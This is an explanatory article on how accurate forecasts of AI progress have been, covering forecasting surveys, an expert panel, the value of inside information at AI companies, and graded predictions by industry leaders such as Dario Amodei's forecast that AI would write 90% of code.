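| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
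| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some respondents explained their forecasts. On RE-Bench, those who looked at past rates of improvement tended to forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result fell within that range. On Cybench, many set the trend aside because they thought the hacking exercises were too hard for AI, or that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might worry people. The median forecast was 20 points too low.

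Judging difficulty could also make a forecast too high. In Epoch AI's analysis, the writer says they had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most graduate problems should score close to that. The best score was 40.7%, because the difficulty levels didn't separate the problems AI could solve from the ones it couldn't.

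The accuracy of an extrapolated trend also depends on its starting point. The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck, because it combined forecasts from before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high.

Respondents underestimated revenue partly because its growth sped up. Many expected it to double or triple as it had before, but it grew 4.8 times. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. That explains only part of the miss, because the median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion.

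The survey suggests that people forecasting AI test scores a year ahead should extend the trend unless they have a specific reason not to, and that feeling the test is hard isn't enough. Knowledge of AI still helps them decide which trend to extend and whether it has recently changed.

Respondents did worse on questions about risk. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for their ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much AI could help novices with biology.

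The survey is also a small test of the optimism argument. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the next year's scores on the research-related tests slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the gap.

### How wide people's ranges are

Over a third of the AI Digest respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell within about 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The ranges were roughly wide enough for most of the tests but much too narrow for revenue.

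The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) found much worse overconfidence among readers of a personal website. Carlini asked 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and requested ranges that people were 90% sure of. One question was about how AI would rank in a programming contest, and people could answer with a range as wide as 0% to 100%. Their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half will miss the result, whatever it is, when only a tenth should.

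Some of Carlini's readers probably gave ranges that were already wrong, because they put AI in the bottom half of human contestants when Carlini thought the best model was in the top half. Carlini's readers weren't necessarily specialists, and the people who chose to give ranges to the AI Digest may have been its more careful respondents, so the two results may differ because of who answered.

AI Digest has since launched a 2026 edition, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It covers test scores, revenue, how much AI helps people with their work, and public opinion. Nobody can grade it fully until the year is over.

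### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly and asking for written reasons. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The Institute compares their forecasts with those of the panel's superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

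The panel shows little difference between the forecasts of industry staff and academics. In the first three rounds, the Institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups on questions about AI progress. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel can't show whether people who see unreleased models forecast differently.

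As a group, the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did, but faster progress than the public, whose median forecast was lower than the experts' in 71% of comparisons.

One question in the first round described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as closest to what had happened. The Institute first reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A panelist who was certain that progress would land halfway between moderate and rapid would predict half the votes for each. The Institute changed its description of the results after critics pointed this out.

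Critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Even someone who expected almost no progress would have had to choose it. A coauthor of the report replied that the question asked for the closest match, so the slow option also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

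### When superforecasters expected faster progress

In the panel's early rounds, experts usually expected more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. By the round of April 20 to May 11, 2026, the order had reversed on some questions. On METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than experts, 2047 against 2050.

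For the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first round and this one. On a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which could reflect their willingness to change their minds or just their lower starting point.

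The task-length forecasts also imply that progress would slow down. The longest tasks were about 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, more than two years before the experts' date. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown. On May 8, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress both groups expected by December had already happened.

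### How accurate the panel has been

The panel began in mid-2025, so few of its questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one early miss, on a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (Todd's comparison gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems.)

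A reader's comment on the Institute's post makes the miss look smaller. The hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those four had combined. A forecast on such a small test can be wrong by 20 points because a model solved three more problems than expected.

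The panel's early forecasts also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2025, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave it 30% or less. AI produced a solution about a year later. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master nearly all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but it had come close by September 2026. Although the experts were closer than the public on FrontierMath and on the general direction of progress, their forecasts were still years too late.

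## Forecasts made inside AI companies

The expert panel included too few people from leading AI companies to show whether those who see unreleased models forecast better, and nobody has run a tournament to test this. The evidence is limited to one careful guess at how much more insiders know and scattered public predictions by company leaders and staff.

### How far ahead insiders can see

Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated the value of inside information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). Shlegeris judged that the private information a researcher gets from a job at a leading AI company is about as useful as learning everything two and a half months earlier than they otherwise would. Company staff whom Shlegeris asked typically gave a similar answer.

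The figure doesn't quite measure forecasting advantage, because Shlegeris was judging what would help with AI safety. Shlegeris also talks to company researchers all the time, so someone who only reads the news would gain more from the job.

Insiders were sometimes much further ahead. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. By November 2023 it also had an early form of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept it secret for ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" result, a rule for splitting a training budget between a bigger model and more data, before Google DeepMind published it.

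In other cases, insiders were as surprised as everyone else. The people who built ChatGPT didn't expect the public's reaction to it. Most people, including employees of US AI companies, seem to have underestimated V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Even perfect knowledge of the next two and a half months would help little with distant questions. If each month adds the same variance to uncertainty about AI, an insider with that knowledge has a typical error √(1 − 2.5/T) times as large as an outsider's on a question T months away.

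| How far away the question is | How much smaller the insider's typical error is |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 24% |
| 1 year | 11% |
| 3 years | 4% |

Inside information can give forecasters more than a head start, because some secrets change the forecast for years ahead. Anyone who knew in late 2023 that training models to reason was working had grounds to expect faster progress for some time. An outsider who extended the public trend would have started a few months behind and also underestimated the rate of progress.

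### Why the lead is small, and when it could grow

AI companies keep secrets from each other and divide information among their own staff. An employee at one company has to wait for a competitor's announcement like anyone else, though rumors travel between companies. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Companies can also misjudge what their rivals know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI, though secretive about training models to reason, wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

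Competition also shortens insiders' lead. A company that holds back a finished model for seven months now risks falling behind, so most release models soon after testing them. Other developers publish models that anyone can download and study, and these aren't far behind the best private ones. Shlegeris therefore expects few technical secrets to matter much, and thinks the most valuable inside information is about safety, such as how a company shapes a model's character or how its managers react to signs of misbehavior.

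Commenters on Shlegeris's post disagreed about some of this. One wrote that people inside a company work on an idea for years before the company knows it will succeed, so insiders hear about promising directions very early. Some doubted that the downloadable models are as close behind as their test scores imply, because their developers may have trained them on the test questions or on the outputs of better models. Another thought working at an AI company could make people worse informed in one respect, since employees who believe they know the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it.

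Shlegeris expects the lead to shrink at first and then possibly to grow a lot. If one company's AI systems speed up its own research, it may pull so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models to keep customers. It could instead sell finished products, which reveal less about the underlying models. If AI is also progressing faster by then, being two months behind would mean missing more progress. Laws could reduce the lead, and California already requires companies to report regularly to the state on the risks of models they use internally.

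Events in 2026 are consistent with both parts of this account. Anthropic began using its Mythos model internally a month before it published test results, and at the time it had no plans to release the model. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, its Claude models had written over 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

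Outsiders learned these things within weeks or months, but Anthropic chose which figures to publish and when. The June post also included the share of code Claude had written before February 2025, which would have been very useful to anyone judging a prediction Anthropic's chief executive made in March 2025.

### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it, though programmers would still decide what to build and how.

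A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) soon dropped the "may" from Amodei's forecast, stating that he expected AI to be writing all code by the following year.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Even on the most generous reading, that he meant Anthropic's own, the forecast was well short of coming true by its deadline. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, used public statements and private conversations to estimate that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the shared codebase. The other figures below come from Anthropic and from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

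| Code | When | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merged at Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Merged at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Merged at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| New code at Google | Fall 2025 | 50% |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Contributed by 979 professionals who use AI at work | 2025 | 42%, including code that AI "significantly assisted" |

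Amodei's forecast got the date wrong but the direction right, and calling it a miss understates its accuracy because the starting point was so low. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, his 90% was about 40 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been nearly 50 points too low. By May 2026, 14 months after the talk, his figure was within ten points of the share Anthropic measured. The company calls its measure conservative, partly because some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude weren't written by a person either.

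Greenblatt also converted the prediction into a probability. If Amodei thought there was a 50% chance of reaching 90% within four and a half months, he would have given about a 65% chance of reaching it within six months. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Greenblatt had expected the prediction to fail, and in October 2025 estimated that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months in all. His estimate has held up well.

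Insiders should do best on this kind of question. It concerned a product Anthropic had just launched and, on the generous reading, the work of Anthropic's own employees. The company could also influence the outcome by encouraging its engineers to use Claude. Despite these advantages, Amodei expected the outcome in six months, and it took more than twice as long.

Amodei later defended the prediction in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. He called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it held "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Greenblatt found this more worrying than the original error, and advised people to rely on precise figures in official documents rather than off-the-cuff remarks. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. According to Anthropic's June 2026 post, its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental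 code, which the 80% figure leaves out.

When the six months ended, The Information asked Claude about the prediction. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys to estimate that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use.

Even an accurate forecast of this number wouldn't reveal much about how productive programmers had become. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction a year later and said that Amodei was probably right about the percentage by then, but that AI was writing a lot of software that nobody would otherwise have written.

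### Other dated predictions

Two collections let readers check more predictions against their original wording. jessicata, who posts on the forum LessWrong, gathers and grades predictions about AI each year, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a running scorecard of prominent ones. Most of the predictions below come from jessicata's list.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
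|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | It wasn't |
| Aidan McLau of OpenAI, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | An AI system solved one in September 2026 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | They did in programming, with little sign of it elsewhere that year |
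| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | AI works alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | 12-hour tasks by about March 2026, at 50% reliability |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones in 2028 and beyond | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Whether Altman's prediction about AI agents came true depends on who grades it. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" enter the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. But at Anthropic, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. If change in one industry is enough, the prediction came true on time. The word "may" also makes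 the prediction consistent with almost any outcome.

Schrittwieser's forecast was right on the usual measure, the length of task AI can complete half the time. At 80% reliability, that length was only about three hours in spring 2026. McLau's 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% guess, although the event did happen nine months after the deadline.

OpenAI made the opposite mistake. It had unreleased models and knew its own research plans, yet it expected only "very small" discoveries in the year it published one of the most important in mathematics. The forecast may have been deliberately modest, and the company said it could be wrong. Still, if insiders could see far ahead, their advantage should have been clearest here. Todd names Eric Schmidt, who left Google years earlier, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics.

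The record of forecasts made inside AI companies looks very different depending on how strictly it is graded. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts, only one of which had come true by its date. jessicata judged that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but noted that people who make bold short-range predictions tend to be the optimists. Todd looked instead at how late the events were, and concluded that company leaders had predicted them a little too early and nearly everyone else too late. According to Todd, someone who took leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

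Todd's rule fits the 90% prediction, which took at least 14 months to come true. But the rule is loose, since it covers anything from arriving on time to taking three times as long as predicted, and Todd worked it out after seeing the results.

*AI 2027*, the fast-progress scenario led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, can be compared with events more precisely because it included many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, something the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. The scenario underestimated revenue, though. It projected $38 billion in yearly revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

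### Predictions that are not yet due

The most consequential predictions can't be scored yet. Anthropic stated in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said much the same that January, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. But at the Council on Foreign Relations in March, he gave a longer range of two to four years, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". At 75%, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.06 if it comes true by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't, where lower is better.

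Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also by Greenblatt, expects it to be clear by mid-2027 that Anthropic's forecast was wrong. But Greenblatt's own forecast already looks too slow. It had AI making research engineers at leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, and succeeding more often than not on tasks that take an engineer a full day. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR found that Mythos could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, though those tasks may be easier than the ones Greenblatt had in mind.

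Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". In June 2026 Anthropic still reported large gaps between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue. Altman forecast that AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029.

### Why a public prediction may not be a best estimate

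Executives who speak in public usually have goals besides forecasting accurately. Predicting rapid progress can attract investors, recruits and customers, or support a policy. Amodei made the 90% prediction in a talk where he also argued that the US must restrict chip exports to China, a case that is stronger if powerful AI is near. Warnings can also benefit a company. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public when it warned that AI might soon improve itself and called for ways to slow development.

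Some public statements are meant to lower expectations. In January 2025, two weeks after writing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Altman asked fans to expect less. Fortune (2025) reported that teasers from OpenAI's own employees had started rumors that the company had already built AGI.

A leader can also state a date honestly and still be misunderstood, because the most likely year for an event can come well before the year by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely path, so events should happen later than in the scenario more often than not. If Amodei's dates are also most likely years, readers who take them as 50% dates will think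 his forecasts are less accurate than they are.

A motive to exaggerate makes a prediction weaker evidence, but doesn't by itself make it wrong. Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of announcing that powerful AI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance that it was near should raise that estimate only to about 34% after hearing the announcement.

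Listeners can also correct for a steady exaggeration, for example by doubling the waiting times given by a leader who always names half the true figure. But the errors in the record aren't steady. Schrittwieser's forecast came true on time, Amodei's took more than twice as long as predicted, and OpenAI expected progress in mathematics to take years longer than it did.

### How much extra weight insiders deserve

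*Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, argued in December 2024 that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to insiders' forecasts. It followed reports that the next models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disappointed the companies. Industry leaders had assured people for years that making models bigger would keep working, then changed their story within weeks.

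Some critics argue that the reasons to trust insiders' forecasts are weak. Several companies are close to the state of the art, so private information gives insiders a lead of a few months at most, which matters little for a three-year forecast. Whistleblowers who came forward turned out to be speculating about safety much as everyone else was. Universities have as much technical expertise as companies, and forecasting AI mostly means extending trends, which doesn't take much expertise. How a technology develops also depends on business and society, and engineers who overlook this become overconfident, as the makers of self-driving cars did for most of a decade.

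A commercial incentive worked against these weak reasons. Ilya Sutskever praised scaling while at OpenAI, which needed money to scale, and talked about the limits of scaling after founding a company with much less to spend.

The essay is some evidence for its own argument. Writing from public information, Narayanan and colleagues expected rapid progress from models that reason before answering. They also identified why these models weren't yet good agents, and thought the problems were fairly easy to solve. Within a year, AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code.

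The best argument against dismissing forecasts by AI company leaders is their record so far. The leaders had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but they expected progress to be only a little faster than it was. Surveys, panels and superforecasters had less at stake and underestimated the pace of progress, often by years. On most measures of capability, the average expert was further from the truth than the leaders were.

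Insiders may also have an advantage beyond a lead of a few months. Amodei recalled in the 2025 talk that in 2019 and 2020 a group at OpenAI noticed models improving steadily with more computing power and data, when training one cost $1,000 to $10,000. They predicted that the trend would continue up to models costing billions, and that within five years AI would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. By 2025 it did both. Their information didn't stay secret for long, but they had worked with it closely enough to believe it when most people didn't.

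That example is weaker evidence because Amodei told the story after his forecast had come true, and he became the head of a large AI company partly because it did. People who were just as sure about self-driving cars don't get invited to explain their reasoning. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress would also make anyone who always predicts fast progress look accurate, with or without inside information.

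The case for giving insiders' forecasts extra weight is therefore strongest on questions about what a company's own models will do in the next few months, where inside information reduces error most. For forecasts several years ahead, the case rests on insiders' judgment of the trend, which has a good but short record. The case is weakest for effects outside the companies. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said in 2025 that models able to automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028 were "near guaranteed". Someone who sees unreleased models may have a good idea of whether models will be able to do this, but has hardly any advantage in judging whether employers will use them for it.

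Narayanan and colleagues thought a systematic study of ten years of insiders' predictions would be worth doing. Existing lists are short and mostly contain predictions that attracted attention, few of which came with a probability.
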